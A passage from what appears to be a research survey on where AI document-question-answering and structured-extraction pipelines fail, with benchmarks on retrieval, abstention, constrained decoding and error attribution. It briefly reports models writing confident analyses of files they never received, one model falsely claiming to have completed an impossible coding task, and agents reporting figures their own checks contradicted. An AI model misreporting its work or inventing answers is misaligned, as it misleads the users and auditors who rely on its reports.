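Relying on memory is also risky when a document has changed. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) took text that supported the correct answer and changed one document in it to a conflicting one. This reduced accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 35.09 to 22.81 percent. These percentages match 20 and 13 correct answers out of 57, so the set may have had only 57 questions, which would make the drop only seven answers.

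When the researchers instead negated the document, often by changing little more than a word such as "not", accuracy tended to be higher than one might expect. They suggest that the model picked out the right name because the sentence still looked almost the same, even though it now contradicted the answer. This counts as a success in the test, but the same behaviour would be dangerous with a contract. If an amendment says that a supplier is no longer liable for late delivery, a model that matches names and phrases may still report that the supplier is liable.

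Leung and colleagues rarely traced wrong answers to background knowledge or fabrication. Answering from memory may therefore cause few wrong answers while still inflating test scores.

### Getting the calculation wrong

Many business questions need a figure that isn't printed anywhere. In the invented manufacturer's balance sheet, total liabilities rose from 3,865 to 4,210 thousand dollars. The growth rate is the increase divided by the earlier figure:

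(4,210 − 3,865) / 3,865 ≈ 8.9%

If the model divides by the later figure, it gets 8.2 percent. Both numbers came from the right row and columns and the arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because the model used the wrong formula. Better parsing, better search or a calculator would not fix this. The Databricks agents also made errors of this kind.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) gives October 2026 results for the leading agents. Each had to find and report one figure from scanned Treasury records, using the same commercial OCR reader. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8 percent of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0 percent. Argon was usually right when it answered but often ran out of time, while Opus was faster and misread more. A business that can wait for an answer might reasonably prefer Argon despite its lower score.

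Most failures were wrong numbers, often only one digit off. These look like reading errors, so many of them fit the parsing view. But the agents also tended to report the printed figure even when their own check contradicted it. An agent that adds up a column and gets a different total has a reason to look at the page again or flag the figure for a person. Reporting it anyway is a failure of the model, whatever caused the original mismatch. The test's developers work at Veris AI, which built the simulated file storage used in the test, and they released the test with the company that makes the OCR reader.

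### Answering when the evidence is missing

Sometimes search returns nothing useful, or the document doesn't contain the requested value. If the model answers anyway, the error may seem to belong to an earlier stage, because the model lacked the right evidence. People who blame the model reply that it had enough to see that the answer wasn't there.

Retrieved text can make models less likely to abstain. In the test by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6 percent with retrieval. The share declined fell from 84.1 to 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4 to 31.2 percent for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, because a model with evidence should answer more often. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. The researchers suggest that having any text may increase a model's confidence.

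Blocking every answer for which the text is insufficient would prevent some errors, but it would also block many correct answers, because the leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly. Sometimes the correct answer was a guess between two options, and sometimes the model's training had supplied a missing detail or the whole answer. Someone looking for a quick lead might find these answers useful, but an auditor can't rely on a figure that the file doesn't support.

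As a compromise, Joren and colleagues asked the model how likely its answer was to be right, had a smaller model judge whether the text was sufficient, and combined the two in a formula that predicts errors. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions it answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10 percent. A company can lower the threshold to reduce mistakes, but the system will then answer fewer questions.

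Later results on abstention are mixed. The best model in Dilmegani's test never invented evidence for a missing metric. In *Does AI Admit When it Can’t Diagnose an SEO Problem?*, Schofield (2026) gave models evidence about why a website was doing badly in search engines. They made the right call 99 percent of the time with complete evidence, but only 51.5 percent of the time when one observation was missing from otherwise complete evidence.

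Schofield's test comes from a marketing agency, and diagnosing websites is quite different from reading invoices, but the test may be closer to ordinary business questions in how hard it is to notice what is missing. It is fairly easy to recognize that a metric appears nowhere in a document, but harder to notice that a table lacks only the figure for the right subsidiary, or that a contract is missing the amendment that changes its price.

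### Answering about a file that never arrived

In the most extreme case, the model receives no document. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes how this happens. An upload fails, a link leads to a login page, or nobody has run OCR on a scanned PDF. The software passes on an empty or partial file without an error message. The model then writes a plausible summary from the user's request, the file name and what it learned in training.

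OpenAI tested its models by deleting images from prompts and asking questions about the images anyway. Its o3 model, released in 2025, gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5, released later that year. Both figures are second-hand, taken from Hetzscholdt's essay, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote.

The difference between the two models is strong evidence that the answering model matters, because both faced the same missing image. It also shows that developers can greatly reduce this error. But an error rate of 9 percent, or about one question in 11, is still too high for a system that handles thousands of files without supervision. A model that does well on missing images may also still misreport other failures. According to the same essay, the later GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples in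 an outside test.

A business can deal with missing files without waiting for a better model. Ordinary software can count the pages and characters that reached the model and stop if there are none. A file that arrives with 40 of its 60 pages is harder to notice, because the model still has plenty of real text to write about, but a page count would catch that too.

### Whether training and tests reward guessing

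OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) attributes guessing to how models are trained and tested. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, the problem begins in the first stage of training, when models learn from fluent text that isn't labeled true or false. Later training and testing don't correct it because they reward guessing, as a multiple-choice exam does when it gives no marks for a blank.

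A little arithmetic makes the incentive clear. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a blank or a wrong answer earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than leaving a blank. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs c points. Guessing pays only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a mistake is one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. If the penalty is nine points, the threshold is 90 percent. A business could set the penalty by, for example, comparing the cost of a wrong payment with the cost of having a clerk look up the amount.

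OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead of the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was right on only 24 percent of the questions it answered, compared with 46 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

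SimpleQA doesn't supply a document, so the example shows only how models handle gaps in their memory. Some document tests do create the same incentive to guess. Luo and colleagues told models to reply "Not answerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but every question had an answer and the judge marked all refusals wrong, so a model could only lose points by declining. The FACTS Grounding and Vectara leaderboards don't give credit for unsupported guesses, so the criticism applies to particular scoring rules and not to document tests in general.

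Changing what models learn from may also be harder than the exam comparison suggests. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The models often gave more correct answers afterward, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. The training could also make Mistral 3 abstain more but give fewer correct answers. This was a small experiment with older models, and the sharp fall from o3 to GPT-5 suggests that large developers have found better methods.

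The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that language models are indifferent to the truth of what they produce. If that is right, penalizing wrong answers may teach a model when to decline to answer without changing that indifference. Critics have called this description misleading or a category mistake. For a company processing invoices, the dispute matters less than whether the model leaves the right fields blank.

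Commercial pressure could give developers a reason to discourage refusals even if every public test penalized guessing. Users notice a refusal immediately and may complain about it, while a made-up answer seems correct until someone checks it.

### Whether the blame belongs to the model or its inputs

Critics of this view can cite Seekr's own results. Both models scored above 90 percent when given only the right statement, so they could evidently read it. The extra errors appeared when something other than the model added statements from other years, so on this account the remedy is to stop adding them.

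That is sometimes good advice. If each statement carries a reliable year label, software can remove statements from the wrong years before the model sees them. Seekr's results also show that search caused most of the lost points in the full system, where Llama scored 62.9 points below perfect. Llama lost five points even when given only the right statement, and ten more when similar ones were added, which leaves about 48 points for search. The split is approximate because the full test excludes unanswered questions, but search's share is large enough to make it the first thing to fix in that system.

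However, search tools often fail to rank the right document first, so passing on several is a sensible precaution. Suppose a tool ranks the right statement first for 60 percent of questions and includes it in the top few for 80 percent, and that the model always fails when the right statement is missing. With Llama's scores, the system would answer 0.60 × 0.95, or 57 percent, of questions correctly from one statement and 0.80 × 0.85, or 68 percent, from several. Passing on more statements helps as long as it makes the right one at least 12 percent more likely to be included. Some questions also need several years' statements, such as how a figure has changed, and a model that confuses the years will fail on these however good the search is.

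The objection also depends on models reading single documents very well. They did so on Seekr's 80 questions, but the newer models tested by Luo and colleagues answered about a quarter of their questions wrong when given one document. When these models received the same extra documents, Grok 4.3 lost 17 correct answers and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost two. If the inputs caused all the errors, changing the model would not make so much difference.

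A wrong answer may result both from missing evidence and from the model's failure to use the evidence it has. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) describes a way to test for this. The researchers rerun a question that a system answered wrongly, once with the missing evidence added, once with irrelevant text deleted, and once with both changes. If each change fixes the answer on its own, naming a single cause makes little sense. They also check whether a diagnosis made with one model holds for another, since a stronger model may answer correctly despite irrelevant text that misleads a weaker one. A company that changes its model may therefore have to diagnose its errors again.

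## The view that structured extraction fails at the output

On this view, models read business documents fairly well but fail when they have to write out a large record. An answer to a question usually contains one or two figures, while a record can contain thousands, and the model has to write every one in the right place and form.

A record can be large because its schema has many different fields, as on a tax return, or because a few fields repeat over many rows, as in a list of creditors. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues include a 114-page bankruptcy creditor list with 86,242 values. Even at five tokens per value, a model would have to write more than 430,000 tokens, and one misplaced comma could prevent the receiving program from reading the result.

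### Contextual AI's ExtractBench

The starkest evidence for this view comes from Contextual AI's ExtractBench, published in February 2026. ExtractBench tested six models on 35 PDFs: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each PDF, the model received the whole file and a schema, with an instruction to return only JSON that followed the schema.

| Document type | Fields in schema | Average pages | Tokens in the correct record | Valid outputs | Fields passed |
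|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 137 | 883 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Sports results | 12 | 3 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Research papers | 16 | 42 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| SEC filings | 369 | 60 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

Overall, 107 of the 210 outputs (51 percent) were valid. The credit agreements were by far the longest documents but needed the shortest records, and the four models that could open them returned valid output every time. Research papers have a small schema, but their reference lists make the records long, and most of their outputs were invalid. We would expect this pattern if writing a long record were harder for the models than reading a long document.

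No model produced a valid record for an SEC filing, although these records are about as long as those for research papers. A broad schema therefore seems to make valid output harder to produce, apart from any effect of length. But the benchmark has only five schemas, so it can't separate the effect of breadth from that of other differences between filings and papers.

#### What the 4.6 percent measures

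The paper's overall pass rate is 4.6 percent, or 844 of 18,516 fields. Every field in an invalid output counts as failed, and the SEC schema accounts for 15,498 of the fields, or 84 percent. Because the SEC filings failed, the overall pass rate could not have exceeded 16.3 percent. The pass rate for the remaining fields is 28.0 percent.

Anthropic's service had a 100-page limit on PDFs at the time, which also lowered the result because neither Claude model could process any of the ten credit agreements. Excluding those attempts as well as the filings, the pass rate is 30.6 percent and 72 percent of outputs are valid. These results are still poor for business use, but much less discouraging than 4.6 percent.

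The reasons for the 103 invalid outputs only partly fit the view that models run out of room:

| What went wrong | Outputs |
|---|---|
| The model returned nothing | 41 |
| A comma followed the last item in a list or object | 31 |
| The PDF had too many pages | 20 |
| The JSON stopped partway | 9 |
| The input was too long | 2 |

Only nine outputs visibly stopped partway. The empty responses may come from the same problem, since GPT-5 succeeded on every credit agreement but returned nothing for most longer records. The paper doesn't establish the cause.

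The extra commas account for 20 of the 42 failures on SEC filings. Strict JSON doesn't allow a comma after the last item, though JavaScript does, and a short program could remove it. Ferguson and colleagues scored these outputs as zero without repairing them, so nobody knows how many of the values inside were right.

The length of the filings' records is also unclear, because the main text gives an average of 24,418 tokens and an appendix gives about 2,900. The smaller figure may cover only the values, in which case field names, brackets and other punctuation made up nearly nine-tenths of what a model had to write for a filing.

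#### Wrong values in valid records

Valid records also contain errors, which suggests that output is not the only obstacle. The paper reports 72.9 percent accuracy for these records and warns that they tend to be the easier cases. By its own counts, however, only 844 of the 1,874 schema fields in the 107 valid outputs passed, or 45 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from how it scores lists.

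By the same counts, models working with the smaller schemas lost 884 fields because the output was invalid and 1,030 in valid outputs, excluding the filings and the oversized PDFs. The scoring was harsh on some of the 1,030, because it can fail a nested list of athletes for its structure even when most of the names and times are right. Still, making every output valid would have left many fields to correct.

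### How constrained decoding works

Invalid output has a direct remedy, called constrained decoding, which prevents a model from writing anything that the schema doesn't allow. It works as follows:

1. Before the model starts, software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the record.
2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as it always does.
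3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, picks a token, and repeats the process for the next one.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rescaling as a division:

new probability = old probability / Z

Here, Z is the total probability the model had given to the allowed tokens. Suppose a model is filling in the invented manufacturer's total liabilities. The correct value is 4210000, and the schema requires a plain number. For simplicity, each possible value is one token in this example.

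| What the model might write | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4210000, the right value | 40% | 57% |
| "$4,210,000", the right value as text | 30% | 0% |
| 3865000, the previous year's value | 20% | 29% |
| 4210, the unscaled value | 10% | 14% |

The software removes the dollar version, so Z is 0.7, and divides the other probabilities by 0.7. This raises the probabilities of the right value and both wrong ones in the same proportion. The grammar allows all three because they are numbers, and it contains no information about what the page says.

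Constrained decoding can also force an error. If the schema permits only a number in a field, the model must output a number even when the document has none. A schema should therefore allow null wherever a value may be missing. Constrained decoding also doesn't guarantee a complete record, because the model can reach its output limit before it closes the last bracket.

#### The providers' structured modes

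OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a structured mode that uses constrained decoding, a method meant to produce valid output. But when Ferguson and colleagues repeated their 210 attempts in this mode, the share of valid outputs fell from 51 to 37 percent.

Most of the fall in valid records came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected outright because each supports only some features of the schema language. Ordinary prompting had produced 26 valid résumé records, while structured mode produced none. No SEC filing succeeded with either method.

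On the remaining types, structured mode did no overall harm: models passed 608 fields with it and 604 without it. These counts use the individual model results because the paper prints lower totals for two document types than those results imply. Although the overall totals were similar, scores on research papers changed greatly with structured mode. GPT-5.2 rose from 6.2 to 51.0 percent and GPT-5 from zero to 32.3 percent, while both Claude models fell to zero, with Sonnet dropping from 49.0 percent.

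The paper suggests that keeping to a grammar may compete with a model's attention to the document. Its main example is GPT-5, whose score on credit agreements fell from 86.9 to 70.0 percent. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro improved slightly on the same agreements, so the evidence for a general loss of accuracy is weak. The evidence that providers reject complicated schemas is much stronger.

### Missing rows in long records

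LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, published in July 2026, is larger and closer to ordinary office work. It has 370 documents of 67 types, including invoices, fund holdings, tax returns and bankruptcy filings. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues tested 14 systems on it. Some were vision-language models that received the document and schema in one call, and some were commercial extraction services. Others were coding agents, which can inspect a file, write programs to process it and check the result.

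The table shows F1 by document length for six of the systems. A document for which a system returned nothing counts as zero.

| System | Up to 10 pages | 11–50 pages | Over 50 pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one call | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, one call | 77.4% | 76.4% | 35.8% | 74.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, coding agent | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
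| Codex with GPT-5.5, coding agent | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% | 93.6% |
| Reducto Deep Extract, service | 94.2% | 80.5% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, service | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% |

Gemini's accuracy fell sharply on long documents, mostly because it omitted rows. Its precision there was 83.7 percent and its recall 26.5 percent, so most of what it returned was right, but it left out nearly three-quarters of the values. On tables of more than a thousand rows, its F1 was 1.5 percent.

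A small example shows how this failure looks to a user. Suppose a fund's report lists 100 holdings, and a model copies the first 60 perfectly and then stops. If each row counts as one value, the scores are:

precision = 60/60 = 1.0

recall = 60/100 = 0.6

F1 = 2 × 1.0 × 0.6 / (1.0 + 0.6) = 0.75

If a model correctly extracts 60 of a report's 100 rows and omits the rest, checking those 60 against the report will reveal no mistakes. The output can also be valid JSON if the model closed the list after row 60. The extraction's F1 score is 0.75, the same as for a complete list with a quarter of its rows wrong, so a buyer needs to see precision and recall separately.

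A low score can also mean that entire documents failed. The service Datalab's precision and recall on long documents were both 40.5 percent. The equal figures suggest that some documents came back empty, and most of Datalab's failures across the benchmark were timeouts. A business would notice an empty result much sooner than a list that ends at row 60.

The benchmark has some evidence against the explanation that models drop rows because they fail to read the later pages. In one group of documents, the task is to extract a few facts from a long text, typically 35 values from 25 pages. Gemini scored 87.9 percent on this group, the same as on short documents, so reading a lot of text was evidently less of an obstacle than writing a lot of rows. The long group has only 20 documents, though, and some have complex tables that are hard to read for other reasons.

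Coding agents can write a short script to copy thousands of rows instead of writing each row themselves. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues told them to prefer this approach for large, regular tables, and Claude Code scored 87.8 percent on tables of more than a thousand rows. This is good evidence for the output view, because changing how the record was written avoided most of the loss.

Part of the agents' lead comes from stronger models, but the same model also did better as an agent. GPT-5.5 scored 88.7 percent in one call and 93.6 percent when it ran as an agent in Codex, which removed about two-fifths of its errors. More expensive models didn't always score higher. Google's Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro models scored 79.6, 79.8 and 78.2 percent in one call, although Pro cost more than 20 times as much per page as Flash-Lite.

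#### What each page costs

Averaged over all documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 1.0 cent per page, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus 8.1 cents, Claude Code 16.2 cents and Codex 27.8 cents. Over a million pages, each extra cent per page adds $10,000. LlamaIndex presents its service as more accurate than the coding agents at no more than half the cost.

That is true of the average, but most of the documents were short. An agent does a fair amount of work on any file, so its cost per page falls as the file grows:

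| System | Cents per page, up to 10 pages | Cents per page, over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 21.4 | 3.4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 35.8 | 4.3 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 38.0 | 50.6 |

At these rates, a 100-page document costs $3.40 with Claude Code and $7.50 with Agentic Plus, which is about six points more accurate. Gemini costs 24 cents but misses most of the rows. A company that mainly processes one-page invoices would reach different conclusions, since Gemini scored nearly 88 percent on short documents for about a cent per page. All prices are list prices from July 2026.

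### Whether large schemas still fail

LlamaIndex's benchmark includes 35 documents with schemas of more than 150 fields, so it can test whether the failure that Contextual AI found in February persisted in July. Four documents use a 152-field schema for W-2 wage statements, and 13 use a 175-field schema for oil and gas filings. The other 18 are income tax returns, whose schemas each have more than three times as many fields as the one every model failed on in February.

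| System | F1 on large schemas | Documents with no output |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 0 of 35 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 89.4% | 0 of 35 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, one call | 87.8% | 0 of 35 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 42.0% | 18 of 35 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 31 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one call | 0% | 35 of 35 |

The failure persisted in some systems but had disappeared in others. The strongest counterexample is Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open model that a company can run on its own computers. It returned every record in a single call, with constrained decoding enforcing the schema. A model can therefore sometimes handle a broad schema without an agent.

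When systems failed, they mostly returned nothing. Claude Code's score of 10.9 percent comes from the four wage statements, on which it must have averaged about 95 percent. Reducto averaged about 86 percent on the 17 documents it completed. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues attribute most of these failures to systems rejecting large schemas or reaching capacity limits. Such limits come from the software around a model at least as much as from the model itself, and a provider can raise them.

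The same distinction may explain an odd result elsewhere in the benchmark. Three Claude models of very different sizes all scored between 29.9 and 31.5 percent in a single call, while Claude Code reached 87.1 percent. Differences in reading ability are unlikely to produce three such similar scores. The paper doesn't explain the result, but a shared restriction on schemas is a more likely cause, given what Ferguson and colleagues found with Anthropic's structured mode.

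The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. LlamaIndex gives credit for the many blank boxes on a tax return, even if the model omits those fields. The correct records for Contextual AI's SEC filings contain an average of 317 single fields and 182 list items. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues didn't run the 369-field schema, so their results don't show how newer models would do on it.

#### The makers' interest in the results

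LlamaIndex's own service, Agentic Plus, ranks first in its benchmark, and *Introducing ExtractBench* announced the two together. For many real documents, a value became the gold answer when several extraction systems agreed on it, and people reviewed only the disagreements. If every system made the same mistake, that mistake became the gold answer. This risk is smaller for the tax and energy forms, where a person checked every field, and for the artificial lists, whose values the makers knew in advance.

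Reducto, a competitor of LlamaIndex, commissioned micro1 to compare six products on 225 documents averaging more than 88,700 fields each. Reducto's service came first, with 99.6 percent precision and recall. The test used the cheaper Agentic version of LlamaExtract, which Reducto also beat narrowly in LlamaIndex's benchmark, by 90.4 to 89.5 percent. Both tests rank that pair the same way, but each company's best product came first in the test that company published.

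LlamaIndex has since put its benchmark on Kaggle, where anyone can submit a system. That makes it easier to check the scores, though LlamaIndex still chose the documents and the scoring rules. The finding about missing rows doesn't depend on where either company placed in its own ranking, because many of the other systems also leave out rows.

### Valid records from short messages

If length and breadth cause most errors, models should make almost none on short records. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on 995 artificial emails about matters such as sick leave, faulty computers and borrowed equipment. The schemas have about five to ten fields, and every value is in the email, so the test involves no page layout or search.

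Gemma3 27B, the best of the open models, got every field right in only about half of the records. Almost all of its imperfect records contained a wrong value. Some of these errors are minor, because the schemas include free-text fields, such as a description of a fault, where different wording can count as a mistake. But missing structure was rare in the better models, which suggests that short records fail mainly because of their contents.

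The study also compared ways of asking for the record. One put the schema and an example in the prompt, and another also had the software enforce the schema. The counts below cover all 22 models and 21,890 attempts.

| Outcome | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
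| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated failed outputs, but the number of completely correct records fell slightly and wrong values rose by 46 percent. Part of the rise comes from how the study counts errors. A failed output has no fields to mark wrong, so any wrong values are counted only once enforcement turns it into a record.

That can't explain the whole rise. Without enforcement, hardly any outputs from the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed, and it produced 433 perfect records. With enforcement, it produced 364. For GPT-4o, which the researchers included for comparison, the number of imperfect records rose from 473 to 555 with enforcement. Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that enforcement moves the work from repairing the structure to checking the values.

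### Whether forcing a format harms accuracy

These results belong to a dispute that began in 2024. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tam and colleagues reported that year that models reasoned less accurately when they had to follow a JSON schema. The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained tests differed in other ways. Several studies in 2026 have tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it.

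Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 Nano, lost almost nothing when asked for a format, and some of their scores rose.

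Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that enforcement by itself does no harm. Their proof assumes that the schema permits the right answer and that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. Under those conditions, dividing by Z can't reduce the probability of the right answer, because Z is at most one. In their experiments on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat free writing when the prompt and format were the same. For example, Qwen3-8B's score on a letter puzzle rose from 69.4 to 72.4 percent.

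The proof also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so in the liabilities example enforcement raises accuracy from 40 to 57 percent. But a company could easily write a program that turns "$4,210,000" into a number. The unconstrained model would then be right 70 percent of the time, and enforcement would lower its accuracy to 57 percent. Both sides can therefore be right about the same model, depending on whether someone cleans up its output. Lee and colleagues did try to recover answers from badly formatted output, which may partly explain why they found a small loss of accuracy.

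*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, similarly concludes that constraints help when they remove formatting errors without disrupting the model's work on the task, but hurt when they turn a visible formatting failure into a wrong answer in a valid format. The accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, also changed when the same constraint ran on different software.

Other results are less reassuring. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. Asking for JSON without enforcing it had a smaller effect, which is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. The paper also reports that one very low early score for Qwen came from cutting off the model's reasoning, so a fault in the set-up can look like harm caused by the format.

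*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports the largest loss, in a test where models produced records such as orders and invoices. For Hermes-4-405B, a very large open model, structured mode lowered the share of correct first attempts from 92.5 to 35.0 percent. It raised a weaker model's share from zero to 75 percent, so a buyer would learn little about either model from an average of the two.

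Much of this research uses puzzles and mathematics, which require reasoning. Copying an invoice number takes little reasoning, so enforcing a format may reduce accuracy less in extraction. The closest evidence comes from *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of extraction from auction catalogs, in which enforcing the schema slightly improved accuracy for most models. One model did slightly better without enforcement, scoring 0.71 instead of 0.69 on a scale from zero to one. The compressed models tested on local computers couldn't produce any valid JSON unless the software enforced it.

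## Whether an error can be traced to one stage

The four views disagree about where errors begin, and different methods of tracing the same error can point to different stages. Researchers can look for the earliest stage that went wrong, replace one stage's output with a perfect one and measure the improvement (oracle substitution), or replay a failed run with one step changed.

### Blaming the earliest fault

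A reviewer can follow a document through the pipeline and stop at the first error. This makes some sense because later steps usually inherit earlier mistakes, but it is hard to automate. The Layer 6 classifier agreed with human labels for only 57.8 percent of wrong answers.

A more basic problem is that a fault at one stage may still leave the final answer correct. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) required models to name the pages they used, mark the relevant regions on them, state the facts they found there and then answer the question. Only 29 percent of GPT-5.4's correct answers had complete pages, regions and facts, the best result among 18 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, but only 14 percent of its correct answers had complete evidence.

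A reviewer would therefore find a fault at an early stage for most correct answers too, so finding one for a wrong answer is weak evidence that it caused the error. Some of these faults may be only in what the model reports. For example, a model may read the right row but mark its position badly.

### Replacing a stage with a perfect one

Oracle substitution replaces one stage's output with the correct output to measure how much that stage's errors affect the final result. OHRBench did this for parsing with its perfect-text condition, and DocScope does it for finding the page, finding the place on the page and extracting the facts.

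DocScope has 1,124 questions on 273 PDF documents, which average 51 pages and mix text, tables and figures. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and thirteen annotators then supplied the answers and marked the pages, regions and facts that support them. Models receive the whole document as page images, so there is no separate parser or search tool.

Feng and colleagues helped four models in three steps, keeping the earlier help each time:

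1. They gave the model only the pages that contained the evidence.
2. They added the coordinates of the relevant regions on those pages.
3. They added the facts that the annotators had written down from those regions.

Giving the models the right pages raised accuracy by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 11.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model. The regions added little, and the facts gave the largest gain for all four models. With all three kinds of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the four, answered 92.0 percent of the questions correctly, and Ministral3-8B, the weakest, answered 78.6 percent. Both models then had every fact they needed, so their errors on the remaining 8.0 and 21.4 percent of questions were due to reasoning alone.

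Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 70 percent in the main test. If the experiment started from that score, giving the model the right pages recovered about 4 of the 30 missing points, giving it the regions and facts recovered about 18 more, and 8 remained. So for this model, finding the right pages accounted for the smallest share of the lost points. But the documents have at most 100 pages each, and finding a page in one of them is much easier than searching a company's archive.

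The size of each gain also depends on which help the model gets first. Feng and colleagues always gave the pages first and the facts last. A model that already has the facts hardly needs the pages, so in the reverse order the facts would probably account for nearly all of the total gain and the pages for almost none.

The gain from the facts combines better reading with better selection, because annotators wrote down only what each question required, about five facts on average. For the invented manufacturer's balance sheet, such a fact might be "total liabilities at the end of 2025 were $4,210,000". A model that receives this sentence can't misread a digit, pick the wrong year or forget to multiply by a thousand.

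Perfecting one step can make another worse. When models had to search the whole document, they tended to mark large regions that happened to include the evidence. When given only the right pages, some marked smaller regions and missed the evidence. In one example, GPT-5.4 marked a single row of a financial table, several rows away from the right one. A step's error rate on ordinary input may therefore not hold when its input is perfect.

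### One misread chart, two explanations

Feng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is perceiving the page and extracting facts from it. They also reviewed nearly 200 errors by hand. Among the errors where a model found roughly the right place but stated a wrong fact, 76.5 percent were misreadings of tables, charts, text or other visual elements.

People who blame the model and people who blame parsing can both cite this result as evidence. The model had the right page and still got the fact wrong, but misreading a page is also the failure that people who blame parsing describe.

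Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 42 and the software reads it as 47. If a parser made the mistake, 47 is in the text file, the model repeats it, and a reviewer records a preprocessing error. If a vision-language model read the page directly, the reviewer records a model error. The same vision-language model could do the reading in both setups, and the label would then depend only on whether the software saved the result to a text file before generating the answer.

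The disagreement matters because a misreading and a bad choice of column need different remedies. One way to separate them would be to give the model a perfect transcription of the whole page, including figures the question doesn't need. If accuracy rose almost as much as it did with the annotators' facts, reading would be the main problem. If it rose only slightly, the model would be choosing the wrong figures from a page it could read. Feng and colleagues didn't test this. OHRBench gave models the right page in perfect text, but those were small models from 2024.

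### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay comes from work on agents, which may take dozens of steps before they fail. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a language model to propose several corrected versions of a step. It treats the step as responsible for the failure if substituting any of them, and letting the change affect everything that follows, makes the run succeed.

The difficulty is that agents don't behave the same way every time, so a second attempt may succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this with 62 failed runs from a simulated back office of an online shop. They restarted each run at a random step without changing anything, and 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. If three attempts each had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success would be:

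1 − (1 − 0.277)³ ≈ 0.62

A test that needs only one success in three could therefore hold a harmless step responsible more often than not. Canale and Soulis correct for this by also replaying the agent's original action at the same step, as a placebo:

effect = success rate after the change − success rate after the original action

Thirteen leading models each proposed one change per failed run. After the correction, their changes still raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points on average, so replay can identify real repairs. For five of the 62 failures, none of the proposed changes ever worked. Those failures may have needed two changes, or the models may have missed a single change that would have worked.

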